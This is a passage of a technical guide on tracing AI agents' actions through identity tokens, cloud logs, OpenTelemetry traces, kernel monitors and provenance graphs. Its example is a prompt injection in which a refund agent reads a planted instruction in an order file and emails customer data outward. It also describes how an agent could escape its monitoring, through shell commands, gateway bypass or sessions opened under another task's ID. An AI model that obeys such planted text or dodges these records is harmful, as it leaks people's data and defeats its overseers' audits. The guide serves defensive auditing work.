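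In the refund case, the agent sends the login provider a subject token, which identifies the analyst. It can also send an actor token, which identifies the agent itself. The provider checks its rules and returns a new token for the service the agent is trying to use. RFC 8693 allows two outcomes that affect the log very differently.

With impersonation, the new token identifies only the analyst. The receiving service cannot tell the agent from her, and neither can anyone who reads its log. With delegation, the token identifies her as the subject and puts the agent in an "act" claim:

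```
{ "sub": "analyst-17",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" } }
```

If the refund agent passes work to a sub-agent that reads files, a further exchange can nest the claims. The current actor comes first, with earlier actors inside:

```
{ "sub": "analyst-17",
  "act": { "sub": "file-reader",
           "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" } } }
```

This is a delegation chain, the sequence of principals through which authority passed. It is close to what an investigator wants, but under RFC 8693 the earlier actors are informational only. A service must consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the request. A mistake about an earlier actor may therefore never cause a refusal that would reveal it.

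The claim also has to reach the log. When a program uses a token to assume an AWS role, AWS takes the source identity from an AWS-specific claim, not from "act", so the source identity will be empty if the login provider issues only the standard claims. The source identity is a single string of up to 64 characters, which leaves little room for a chain of names, so in practice the company has to choose one. For the refund task it should be the analyst's, because the role already identifies the agent.

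AgentCore gateway entries identify the caller by fields from the login token, so they may show who the analyst is even when the later S3 entry shows only a role. The token's subject is the agent if the agent logged in as itself, or the analyst if the agent presented a token issued to the analyst. The analyst often appears as an opaque ID that someone has to look up in the company directory.

Ellin's proposed fix for AgentCore, as published, does not get the user's identity into CloudTrail, although Ellin concludes that it does. Teleport issues a signed token for the user, and the gateway verifies it but does not pass it to the tool. An added program, called an interceptor, therefore copies the user's name into the arguments of the tool call. The tool receives the name as a function parameter but still calls AWS under its own role, and CloudTrail doesn't log a program's internal parameters.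 For CloudTrail to record the user, the tool would also have to open a role session with the user's name as source identity.

The same design can check a user's permissions before the tool runs. In Ellin's example, the interceptor blocks a user whose role does not permit updating an order, and a separate authorisation log records the decision. But that log covers only the tool call, not the reads that follow from it.

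### SPIFFE, Entra Agent ID and Google Cloud

For an agent to have its own identity, its runtime must prove which software the agent is. SPIFFE, an open standard for proving the identity of any program, gives each workload (a running piece of software) a name such as spiffe://company.example/refund-agent. A local service checks facts about the running process, such as its machine or container, and issues a short-lived certificate or token with that name. The program needs no stored password that an employee or another program could copy.

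A SPIFFE name identifies software, so it is better for determining which agent acted than whom it acted for. It doesn't include the analyst's name, and fifty copies of the refund agent may share one SPIFFE name, depending on how the company assigns names. It also doesn't show which prompt the agent received. If the planted sentence in the order file determined what the agent did next, the certificate would still be valid and the name correct.

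Microsoft has built agent identities into Entra ID. A blueprint is the template for a kind of agent, and an agent identity is one instance made from it. An agent can also have a user account, which lets it act as a user. According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs include an agentType field that distinguishes agents from people and ordinary programs, and a blueprintId that links an instance to its template.

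Entra's audit logs record changes to the directory, such as the creation of an agent identity, and its sign-in logs record how principals obtained access. Neither records file reads, so an investigator starts from the identity in the Azure storage log entry and then checks in Entra whether it belongs to an agent.

The sign-in logs need some care:

- Agents can sign in as themselves or on a user's behalf, so their sign-ins may appear in any of four logs. Searching only the log for service principals, Azure's usual non-human accounts, would miss an agent acting for the analyst. Filtering on "Is Agent" helps.
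- When a server-side application renews a user's access in the background, the entry shows the network address from the original sign-in, Microsoft notes. The agent's activity can therefore appear to come from the analyst's desk.
- Entra groups repeated sign-ins that match in application, user, address, status and resource into one row, so a count of rows is not a count of sign-ins.
- A script that reads the audit logs through Microsoft's programming interface has to send a special header to receive the values for agent user accounts and blueprint principals. An older monitoring script may not recognise these agents.

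Google Cloud also offers SPIFFE-based identities for individual agents on its managed platform, so an agent with one doesn't need a service account that other programs can also use. For agents that still use service accounts, the serviceAccountDelegationInfo field in Google's audit entries can list, in order, the principals that obtained the account's credentials. Google calls this arrangement impersonation, but unlike impersonation in RFC 8693, it can leave the original caller visible. The field helps only if each caller starts with its own identity. If the agent and the other two reporting programs all start from one stored key, the field can't list them separately.

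### Following the analyst's name through a sub-agent

Suppose the refund agent has a sub-agent read the files. The analyst signs in, and the refund agent's runtime assumes RefundAgentRole with her name as the source identity. The S3 log entries for those reads then depend on how the sub-agent gets its credentials.

| How the sub-agent gets access | Role in the S3 entry | Is the analyst named? | Is the refund agent named? |
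|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the refund agent's session | RefundAgentRole | Yes | Yes, but the sub-agent is not |
| It uses that session to assume ReaderRole | ReaderRole | Yes | Only in the entry for assuming ReaderRole |
| It starts from its own role and receives only a message | ReaderRole | No | No |
| It exchanges a token and uses that to assume ReaderRole | ReaderRole | Only if the login provider fills in AWS's claim | Possibly in the token, not in the S3 entry |

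Role chaining works best here because the source identity persists and the AssumeRole entry links the sub-agent's role to the refund agent's. Both the refund agent's permissions and ReaderRole's trust policy must allow sts:SetSourceIdentity. Otherwise, AWS refuses the request and the sub-agent can't start. An engineer might work around this by giving the sub-agent its own starting credential, but the sub-agent's log entries would then lack the analyst's name.

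The link to the analyst disappears because the two agents communicate only through text. The refund agent sends "read the third-quarter order files", the sub-agent's runtime opens a new session under its own role, and AWS has no information connecting that session to the analyst. Many hosted agents start with a role of their own. On AgentCore, an agent's runtime has one execution role whose permissions apply to everything the agent does, and the agent's code is responsible for obtaining any narrower credentials for particular tools.

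The sub-agent's runtime should take the analyst's name for the source identity from a token that it has verified, and the model should have no access to that value. If the runtime instead copied the name from the refund agent's message, an attacker could choose whose name appears in the log, because the refund agent's model writes that message and may have just read an order file with a planted instruction.

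If the storage belongs to another company, the chain of logged identities may end even earlier. A business application that accepts one API key for a customer's whole organization will log that key but not the AWS identities behind it. The investigator then depends on the agent-side record to connect the key's use to the analyst.

### New identities or better use of existing ones

A survey suggests that most companies cannot yet follow these chains. The identity vendor Strata, which sells a remedy for the problem, commissioned it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments, and another 46% said they could in some. Only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Respondents assessed themselves, and the true share may be lower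 than 28% because a company that has never tried to trace an agent through two roles could easily be too confident.

The Cloud Security Alliance argues that identity systems designed for human workflows are poorly suited to autonomous agents. It wants every meaningful action to be traceable to an agent, the human or system that started it, and the authorisation in force at the time. AWS takes the opposite view, at least for its MCP servers. In a post about them, it reports that customers wanted agents to work with existing permissions, without a separate permissions model for AI, and it offers the MCP marks as a way to treat agent requests differently.

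When an agent runs on a person's credentials and uses a shell, the log loses the mark that separates the agent's actions from the person's, and searching the log can't recover it. A role specific to the agent would preserve the distinction. Roles are an old mechanism, and AWS's security guidance recommends them for agents that run on developers' machines. Microsoft's agent identities also build on an existing mechanism. Microsoft logs an agent identity as a kind of service principal and adds a field to show that it is an agent.

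Existing mechanisms are weakest where a chain crosses from one company or login system to another, and most of the standards work concerns that gap. In 2025 the IETF's OAuth working group had drafts in progress on carrying a user's identity across separate login systems and on transaction tokens, which carry the user's identity and the context of a request through a series of internal services. *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, another 2025 draft, proposed asking the user to consent to a named agent and recording that agent in the "act" claim. It was an individual submission. Such a draft is not a standard, even if a vendor claims to support it, because anyone can submit one and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

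NIST's work is at an earlier stage. The 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues is a concept paper for a possible demonstration project, with existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE as candidates. Its open questions include whether the information attached to an agent's identity should stay fixed or change with the task, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. For the refund report, a fixed identity would distinguish the agent from the two other reporting programs, but would not distinguish the analyst's task from another that the same agent ran for her that morning.

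## Per-task trails: joining the agent's trace to the cloud log

To tell apart two tasks that the refund agent ran for the same analyst on one morning, a company has to give each task an identifier and record it in both the agent's trace and the storage log. The trace links the steps of a run but can miss reads, so an investigator also needs the storage log, which covers the reads but not the steps. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match the two records by time, which stops working once several agents are active under the same role.

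### What an agent's trace contains

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for the steps of an agent's work and for the fields attached to them. A library inside the agent program usually records each step as a span. The library wraps the functions that call the model and the tools, and each time one of them runs, it creates a span with a start time, an end time, its own ID, the ID of the trace and the ID of the span that caused it.

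If the refund agent read the order files with one short program and the identity file with another, its trace might look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent        10:38:02 to 10:43:09
  chat (model name)              10:38:02 to 10:38:10
  execute_tool run_program       10:38:10 to 10:41:48
  chat (model name)              10:41:48 to 10:42:05
  execute_tool run_program       10:42:05 to 10:42:09
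  chat (model name)              10:42:09 to 10:42:51
  execute_tool write_report      10:42:51 to 10:42:53
  chat (model name)              10:42:53 to 10:43:01
  execute_tool send_email        10:43:01 to 10:43:03
  chat (model name)              10:43:03 to 10:43:09
```

Each "chat" span covers one call to the model, and each "execute_tool" span covers one run of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a model call as one that generates a response or requests a tool call.

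The spans can also hold an agent ID and a conversation ID. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, libraries should fill in the conversation ID when they have it readily available, and developers may add it to other spans and logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can emit OpenTelemetry data and sets the conversation ID, model and tool name itself, according to the monitoring vendor Honeycomb.

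One conversation can include several tasks. The analyst might ask for the refund report and then for a staffing chart. A company that wants to tell these tasks apart needs its own field for the task ID.

The conventions mark the system instructions and the message history as "Opt-In", so a library that follows the conventions leaves both out unless someone turns them on. By default, the trace above may show that an email tool ran at 10:43 but not who received the email, and it wouldn't contain the planted sentence.

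The conventions have the status "Development", and their fields keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. One release renamed the field for the model's provider, and another added conventions for MCP. Version 1.42.0 moved the definitions to a separate repository. The schema there was still unreleased when TrueFoundry, an AI gateway vendor, described the move.

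OpenTelemetry tells older libraries to keep using their current version of its field names unless the developer opts in to the new one. Two agents in one company can therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss the other agent's records. Putting the task ID in a field the company defines avoids this, because no OpenTelemetry release will rename that field.

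### Three streams on AgentCore

An agent that runs on Amazon's AgentCore and uses a model from Amazon Bedrock can leave records in three places. The customer has to turn on each one separately.

| Stream | Contents | What the customer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| API calls | CloudTrail entries for gateway calls, S3 reads and other requests to AWS | A trail that selects these data events |
| Model input and output | The raw request and response for every call to a Bedrock model | Model invocation logging |
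| Agent steps | Spans and logs from the agent program | Instrumentation in the agent's code, and trace search in CloudWatch |

According to AWS, AgentCore provides built-in metrics for agents, gateways and memory by default. These help an engineer find a slow agent, but they do not identify a file. To see the agent's steps in CloudWatch, the customer has to add AWS's version of the OpenTelemetry library to the agent's code, according to AWS's setup instructions. AWS lists spans and logs for memory as a default on one page, but says on another that they appear only if the customer enables them. A test write to the agent's memory would show which is true for a given account.

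AgentCore also uses "trace" for something smaller than a whole task. AWS defines it as the record of a single request-response cycle, which may include calls to other agents. If the analyst read the refund report and replied "now add the reasons", her reply would start another trace, so the task ID has to tie the traces together. The platform's session ID can help, because the calling program receives it and could store it next to its own task ID. When Classmethod queried a test agent, the answer came back with a session ID.

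Prompts may have been kept even if the spans contain no text. AWS's *Telemetry setup and delivery* explains that the location of prompts, model replies, and tool inputs and outputs depends on how the agent delivers its telemetry. Model invocation logging may hold another copy, but only for models that the agent calls through Bedrock.

Companies need to review their retention settings before an incident. AWS suggests keeping operational logs for seven days, model invocations for 30 to 90 days, and audit records for as long as regulations require. A company that classes its agents' spans as operational logs will have only the storage log after a week. Under a 30-day rule, the prompts would also be gone after a delay as long as the 84 days in the Australian case.

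### The joining procedure

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls matching operating system events to an agent's actions "not automatic", because somebody has to pass stable identifiers into the tool processes and their logs. The same is true of cloud logs. On AWS, CloudTrail includes the session name in every entry made under a role, so the session name is a good place for the task ID. The role can then identify the agent, and the source identity can identify the analyst.

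1. **Issue the identifier.** When the analyst's request arrives, a service outside the agent creates a task ID, such as refund-7f3a. It stores the ID with her name, the time and the declared task scope.
2. **Bind it to the credential.** The same service assumes RefundAgentRole with the task ID as session name and the analyst's name as source identity. It gives the agent's runtime only the temporary credentials.
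3. **Carry it in the trace.** The runtime puts the task ID on every span and passes it to sub-agents and tool programs. Where a tool calls AWS directly, it also saves the request ID from each response on its span.
4. **Collect the entries.** After the task, a joining program waits for the logs to arrive and removes duplicates. It selects all entries with the task ID, and all others under the agent's role from the same period.
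5. **Match by request ID.** A request ID that appears on both a span and a cloud entry links that step to that read.
6. **Match by task ID.** An entry with the task ID but no matching request ID belongs to the task, though perhaps to no particular step. The program can compare its time and file name with the task's spans to suggest one.
7. **Fall back to time and principal.** For an entry with neither identifier, the program looks for spans by agents that could use that principal at that time. It labels the result as inferred and keeps every candidate if there are several.
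8. **Report what is left over.** The program lists cloud entries without a span and spans without a cloud entry.

The service in the first two steps should run where the agent cannot reach it. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to read its own temporary credentials. If it could also read the credentials used to open new sessions, it could open a session under another task's ID, and the log would attribute its reads to that task.

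When a sub-agent assumes another role, its runtime has to use the task ID as the session name again. A transitive session tag with the task ID is a useful backup.

Many business applications accept only an API key and have no session name. If the application logs a value the caller can set, such as a request label, the runtime can put the task ID there. Otherwise, a separate key for each agent narrows the log entries to that agent, and the joining program has to match those entries to tasks by timestamp.

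### What the unmatched entries mean

Some mismatches are routine, and a company should run a few tasks with known reads to learn how many to expect.

| What the joining program finds | Routine explanation | Explanation that needs an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| A read with the task ID, but no span that mentions the file | A program opened the file, or the tracing library lost a span | Something used the credentials outside the agent's tools |
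| A read under the agent's role with no known task ID | An engineer was testing the role | Someone opened a session without the issuing service |
| A read with the task ID after the task ended | A slow process was finishing | A leftover process or a leaked credential was still in use |
| A span for a read, but no cloud entry | Data events are off, the entry is late, or the tool used a saved copy | The tool reported a read that it did not make, or someone removed the entry |
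| A span and an entry with different file names | The tool turned a short name into a full path | The tool fetched a file that the model had not requested |
| One span with many entries | The tool retried, or fetched a large file in parts | The program opened files outside the task scope |

Late reads are possible because AWS role credentials last at least 15 minutes, and the refund task took about five. A log entry at 10:50 with the ID refund-7f3a would come seven minutes after the agent had finished, while the credentials still worked.

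Sampling can also fill the report with false leads. Many tracing systems keep only a fraction of traces to save money, which is fine for measuring speed. In an audit, though, it leaves most reads without a span, so nobody can pick out the few that bypassed tracing. The company should keep every trace from agents that can reach sensitive data.

### Why time fails on a shared role

Suppose that *n* agents share one role, each makes *r* reads per second, and the joining program accepts any entry within a window of *w* seconds. The expected number of reads by other agents in that window is:

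```
(n - 1) × r × w
```

If three programs each make one read per second, a one-second window contains an average of two reads by the other two programs. If the reads come at random moments, only about 14% of windows contain none of those reads.

The problem is much worse at a larger company. The 5 million reads a day in the logging-cost example come to about 58 per second, if the work is spread evenly over the day. CloudTrail records event times only to the second, so if all the agents shared a role, an investigator who knew exactly when a read happened would still have about 58 entries to choose from.

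File names still make many of these matches possible. If only one agent asked for an order file from 3 July, the log entry for that file is probably that agent's. This method fails when several tasks read the same file, as is common with customer identity files. It also fails when a program works out the file names as it runs, since they may never appear in the trace.

Matching by time is much safer within one task. The session name ties the 10:42:07 read to refund-7f3a, and only one span in that task's trace was running a tool at that moment. The match is weaker if the agent runs several tools at once.

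### Where to make the record

A company can record an agent's actions at four points.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and the links between steps | What scripts and other programs do after a tool starts them | Yes, if its code can change the program or its settings |
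| Tool gateway or proxy | Every call that passes through, with its arguments | Calls that go around it, and what a tool does afterwards | Not if it runs separately, but the agent chooses the arguments |
| Operating system | Programs started, local files opened and network connections | Work on other machines, and often the name of the cloud file | Not without control of the operating system |
| Data service | Every logged request, whichever program sent it | The prompt, the reason and what happened to the data next | Not unless its permissions cover the logs or their settings |

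Records from inside the program are the easiest to read, but they are also the easiest for an agent to escape. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command is enough. A developer can extend the trace by passing its ID to each program that the agent starts, but this works only if those programs are written to use it, and a script that the model has just written probably isn't.

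With hosted assistants, the customer also depends on the vendor for the record. In August 2025 a security researcher reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file without the file's name appearing in the audit record. Microsoft fixed the fault (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025) but reportedly chose not to notify customers (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*). Customers can look for such gaps by having the assistant read a test file and then searching the log for the file's name.

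A gateway works better for auditing when it is the only route to the data. An agent with AWS credentials and a shell can bypass the gateway, just as it can bypass AWS's MCP servers. Removing those credentials would improve the audit more than adding detail to the gateway log.

The data service is the best place to start when finding out which cloud files an agent read, because every read has to go through it. The trace is then the best source for why the agent read them. Recording in the operating system is most useful for agents that write and run their own code.

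### AgentSight and its successors

AgentSight watches an agent from the operating system without any change to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It works in four steps:

1. One eBPF program attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses. It copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption, and the replies after decryption.
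2. Another follows the programs that the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. A filter in the kernel drops events from unrelated programs.
3. A matching program links each model reply to the events that followed. It uses the tree of started programs, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and any file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.
4. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

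In one test, a coding agent read a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the run a likely attack. This is a single staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues give no rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

AgentSight added little to the running time, an average of 2.9% across three coding tasks with three runs each. The increases for the individual tasks were 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%.

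The matching is less certain than Zheng and colleagues claim when they write that their signals "definitively establish causal relationships". A half-second window is reasonable for a command that runs immediately, but it fails when an agent writes a file that another program picks up an hour later. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *AgentLoupe* and add that the later program may not descend from the agent, in which case AgentSight's filter would drop it.

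AgentLoupe gives each interaction with the model a label in the kernel. Any program the agent starts inherits the label. When a labelled program writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens it. A new prompt gets a new label linked to the old one, which stops one label from spreading to everything on the machine.

In two case studies, Bao and colleagues traced actions back to the interaction that set them up, once after the agent had exited and once across two sessions. They have not measured how often the labels are wrong or missing.

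*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) also marks programs and files in the kernel, but leaves out the prompts. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs. Langfuse, which records traces inside the agent program, did not record the later read because nothing had passed the trace ID through the file. The researchers wrote the test and knew the expected result, so it mainly confirms that the rules work as designed. The marks can disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory, and they miss some ways of reading files.

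| System | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | Three coding tasks, three runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | Three coding tasks, five runs each | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same tasks as in Bao and colleagues' AgentSight test | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Repeated program and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |

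Both measurements of AgentSight average 2.9%, and the second came from people with a competing system, which makes the figure more believable. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, AgentLoupe with its labels switched off appeared to make one task 0.1% faster, which is noise. Agent-Warden's figures are not directly comparable with the others because its workload did not involve waiting for a model.

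For cloud data, these systems help most when a file passes through the agent's machine. Suppose the refund agent saves the identity file to disk, and a nightly backup job copies the folder to a shared bucket. The storage log for the upload records the backup job's role but no task ID. The investigator could use a label on the file to trace the upload back to the refund task.

They are weaker at identifying what the agent fetched. AgentSight and AgentLoupe look for messages to and from the model, so a request to S3 may appear only as a connection to an AWS address. They also require control of the machine's kernel, which a company usually lacks on a managed platform such as AgentCore. *Right to History* (2026) gives the operating system a more modest role, as a cross-check on the actions that an agent declares. That role makes sense here, alongside a task ID and the storage log.

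### The refund report, joined

With the task ID in place, read and write logging on and content capture on, the joining program would produce something like this for refund-7f3a:

| Step | Agent's trace | Cloud log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks for the report | Her request, word for word | AssumeRole entry with the task ID and her name | Matched by task ID |
| The agent reads the order files | One tool call and the text of the program | 240 reads | Matched by task ID; one step, many entries |
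| The agent reads the identity file | One tool call and the text of the program | One read at 10:42:07 | Matched by task ID and time; outside the task scope |
| The agent writes the report | One tool call with a request ID | One write | Matched by request ID |
| The agent sends the summary | One tool call with the outside address | No entry in the storage log | Unmatched; check the email service's log |

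The investigator now has to explain one read instead of 241. The model call that ended at 10:42:05 produced the program that opened the identity file, so the investigator examines the input to that call, which includes whatever the first program printed from the order files. If the planted sentence is there, the model received it before generating the program that read the customer data. With content capture off, the same table would still show that the read belonged to this task and fell outside its scope, but the investigator would have to start looking for the cause in the 240 order files.

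## Tracing data from what was read to what was written

The joined record for refund-7f3a lists 241 reads, a report and an outgoing email under one task ID. It would be the same whether the agent had copied a customer's date of birth from the identity file into the email or had used nothing from that file.

### The refund task as a graph

To connect the reads to the email, an investigator can use PROV, a general model of provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* sets out the model, and the documentation for prov, a Python library, summarises its three kinds of node:

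- An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as running a program.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. People and organisations count, so the analyst is an agent in PROV's sense, as is the refund agent.

An entity has fixed aspects, so when someone overwrites an order file the next day, the new version is best treated as a new entity. Each file in the graph therefore needs a version number or content hash as well as a name.

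Tracing relies mostly on four relations. "Used" links an activity to an entity it read, and "wasGeneratedBy" links an entity to the activity that produced it. "WasDerivedFrom" links an entity to an earlier one its content came from. "ActedOnBehalfOf" links an agent to the party that delegated the work. Under W3C's definition, that party keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

Leaving out the first model call and the analyst's request, the graph for the refund task looks like this:

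```
used(run-1, order files)                      240 links
wasGeneratedBy(output-1, run-1)
used(call-2, output-1)
wasGeneratedBy(program-2, call-2)
used(run-2, program-2)
used(run-2, identity.csv)
wasGeneratedBy(output-2, run-2)
used(call-3, output-1 and output-2)
wasGeneratedBy(report, call-3)
used(call-4, output-1, output-2 and report)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, call-4)
used(send-email, summary)
wasAssociatedWith(send-email, refund-agent)
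actedOnBehalfOf(refund-agent, analyst-17)
```

The runs are the two programs that opened files, and the outputs are what they printed. The calls are requests to the model, numbered in order. The links to files come from the storage log, and the rest comes from the agent's trace. Calls 3 and 4 use both outputs because the runtime sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step.

The graph has no wasDerivedFrom link yet. The logs show that call-4 received text from the identity file's program and then produced the summary, but not that any of that text ended up in the summary.

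### Searching backwards and forwards

A backward query starts from the summary and follows the links to everything that could have contributed to it. The summary came from call-4, which used both outputs and the report. The outputs came from the two programs, and the report came from call-3. The programs used 240 order files and the identity file, so the query returns all 241 files.

A forward query from the identity file shows that its data could have passed through output-2 to calls 3 and 4, and then into the report and the email. A complete graph would also include the agent's final reply to the analyst. The company therefore has three texts to check for customer data, and other people or agents may already have opened the report, which is in a shared folder.

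The graph can also rule things out. No path leads from the identity file to program-2, so nothing in that file can have caused the agent to open it. Every order file does have a path to program-2, through output-1. Any leaked names would have reached the model through output-2, so an investigator looking for them should read that output first. If the second program printed only a count of customers, the model never received their dates of birth.

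In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built a system that records such graphs automatically. They extended PROV with types for AI agents, tools, prompts, model calls and responses. A developer adds one line above each tool function, and their open-source software, Flowcept, captures the function's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model captures each prompt and reply, along with the model's name and settings.

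Souza and colleagues tried it on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model scores the options for the next one, and an agent using GPT-4o picks an option. They showed five queries, including one that traces everything that led to a decision and one that traces where an error began and how it spread. The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and they did not measure how often the graph was incomplete or wrong.

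For the refund agent, this method would also need the storage log, because the agent opens its files through programs it has written. Ancestry also grows quickly, as it does for the printer, where each decision becomes an input to the next. A backward query from layer 1,000 passes through all 999 earlier decisions.

### Why every file becomes a possible source

The backward query returned 241 files as possible sources for a summary that may have needed only one table of totals. This happens with any agent that keeps its whole conversation in the model's input, because every file the agent reads stays there. A query from any later output, even a one-line reply such as "Done", would return the same 241 files.

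Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for cautious tracking. Each piece of data has a label with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. Nobody can follow data precisely through a language model, so a reply inherits the labels of everything in the model's input:

```
readers(reply) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ ...
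writers(reply) = writers(input 1) ∪ writers(input 2) ∪ ...
```

Suppose the analyst, the finance team and the support desk can read the order files, and the analyst and the compliance team can read the identity file. Only the analyst can read both. After the agent opens the identity file, the rule forbids it to share the refund report with the finance team, even if the report contains only totals from files the finance team can already open.

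Cautious tracking doesn't miss a source among the inputs it covers, so it is suitable for enforcing a strict rule. It is much less useful to an investigator, who has to decide which of 241 files to worry about. A narrower task scope would help by keeping unneeded files out of the model's input.

Another way to shorten the list is to regenerate the reply from fewer inputs. Costa and colleagues describe an approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a subset of the messages that is enough to produce a similar reply, then generates the reply from that subset alone. The shorter list is correct by construction because the model saw only those messages.

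### Available, influential or supporting

People use "source" to mean at least three things: a file that was available to the model when it wrote something, a file that influenced what the model wrote, or a file that supports what the model wrote. Wang and colleagues define nine relations to distinguish these meanings, grouped by the kind of evidence that establishes each relation.

| Question | Relations in the survey | How to establish them | In the refund task |
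|---|---|---|---|
| Was the file available? | Use, Generate, Update | Mostly by reading the logs | All 241 files were available to call-4 |
| Did its content carry over? | Derive | Compare the two texts | A customer's date of birth appears in the email |
| Did it influence the step? | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually by changing the input and running the step again | Without the planted sentence, the agent sends no email |
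| Does it support the claim? | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Read both and judge | The order files add up to the refund total in the report |

A source can influence an output without supporting it. For example, the planted sentence might cause the email without giving any good reason to send it. A source can also support an output it didn't influence, as when an order file supports a figure that the model copied from somewhere else. An auditor checking the report's accuracy needs to know which sources support it, while an investigator looking for the cause of the email needs to know which sources influenced it.

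Wang and colleagues argue that a company should log individual steps and nothing finer, and spend the remaining money on the ability to replay a run and a consistent procedure for people to judge whether what an agent read supports what it wrote. This is good advice, because even a log of every token would not establish that what the agent read influenced or supported what it wrote.

For the refund task, a replay needs the old versions of the files, the same model and an email tool that only simulates sending. The investigator can replace the customer comments in some order files with neutral text and see whether the agent still opens the identity file. Testing one file at a time, with ten runs for each, would take 2,400 runs. If a single file is responsible, replacing the comments in half the remaining files each round would find it in about eight rounds, or 80 runs.

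Testing files one at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two order files contain the same instruction, neutralising only one changes nothing, so the investigator would clear both. Halving would find one of them, and further runs with that file neutralised would show that another file still has the same effect.

Researchers have not yet tested such methods from end to end. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that covers the complete chain from evidence through execution to recovery. They sorted the benchmarks into six families and rated each family on seven capabilities. No family got the top rating for provenance relations or for recovery. No independent second rater checked these ratings, and a benchmark outside the catalogue could cover the whole chain. Still, a good result on one link, such as tool calls, is little evidence that a method can trace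 the whole path from a file to an email.

### Following labels while the agent runs

Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built Fides, a system that uses labels to stop unsafe actions before they happen. It needs labels on the data that tools return and a policy for each tool. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice to take it. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read everything in it.

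With cautious labels alone, one untrusted file would block most later actions. Fides avoids this by hiding data from the main model:

1. A tool returns a result. Fides checks whether any part of it has a stricter label than the conversation so far.
2. It stores each such part in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
3. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what is in it.
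4. If the task requires understanding the content, the main model can send a question and the variable to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.
5. The main model can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on its label. Fides checks the policy before every tool call.

In the refund task, the customer comments would go into variables, but the main model would still get the amounts and dates. It could query the separate model for the most common refund reasons and put the answer in the report. A planted sentence might spoil that answer, but it couldn't make the main model look up the identity file, because the main model would never receive that sentence. The confidentiality policy would also block the email if the outside address is not among the permitted readers, whether the email resulted from an attack or from the model's own bad judgement.

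This design was built for prevention, but it could also help an audit. When the separate model writes a text from one variable, the text's inputs are that variable and the question, not everything the agent has read. A backward query from that text would return a much shorter list of inputs.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, a basic agent let through 152 attacks and Fides let through 21. With policy checks on, neither let any through. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues reclassified after checking them by hand.

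The cost is in the ordinary work that the agents no longer finish. The figures below are for GPT-4o with no attack under way.

| Tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

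With checks on, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 model. Many of its failures were intended, because some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Others were mistakes by the model. In one Slack task it fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made the conversation untrusted, and in others it mixed up variable names.

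The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so every attack in the benchmark entered through a correctly labelled field. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it forgot to mark the comment box as untrusted, Fides would show the planted sentence to the main model.

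Fides also tracks only direct flows of data. An agent could look up a person in the identity file and then send one of two fixed messages depending on whether the person is listed. Neither message would contain customer data, but the recipient would learn whether that person is a customer. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block nearly every outgoing action after a confidential read.

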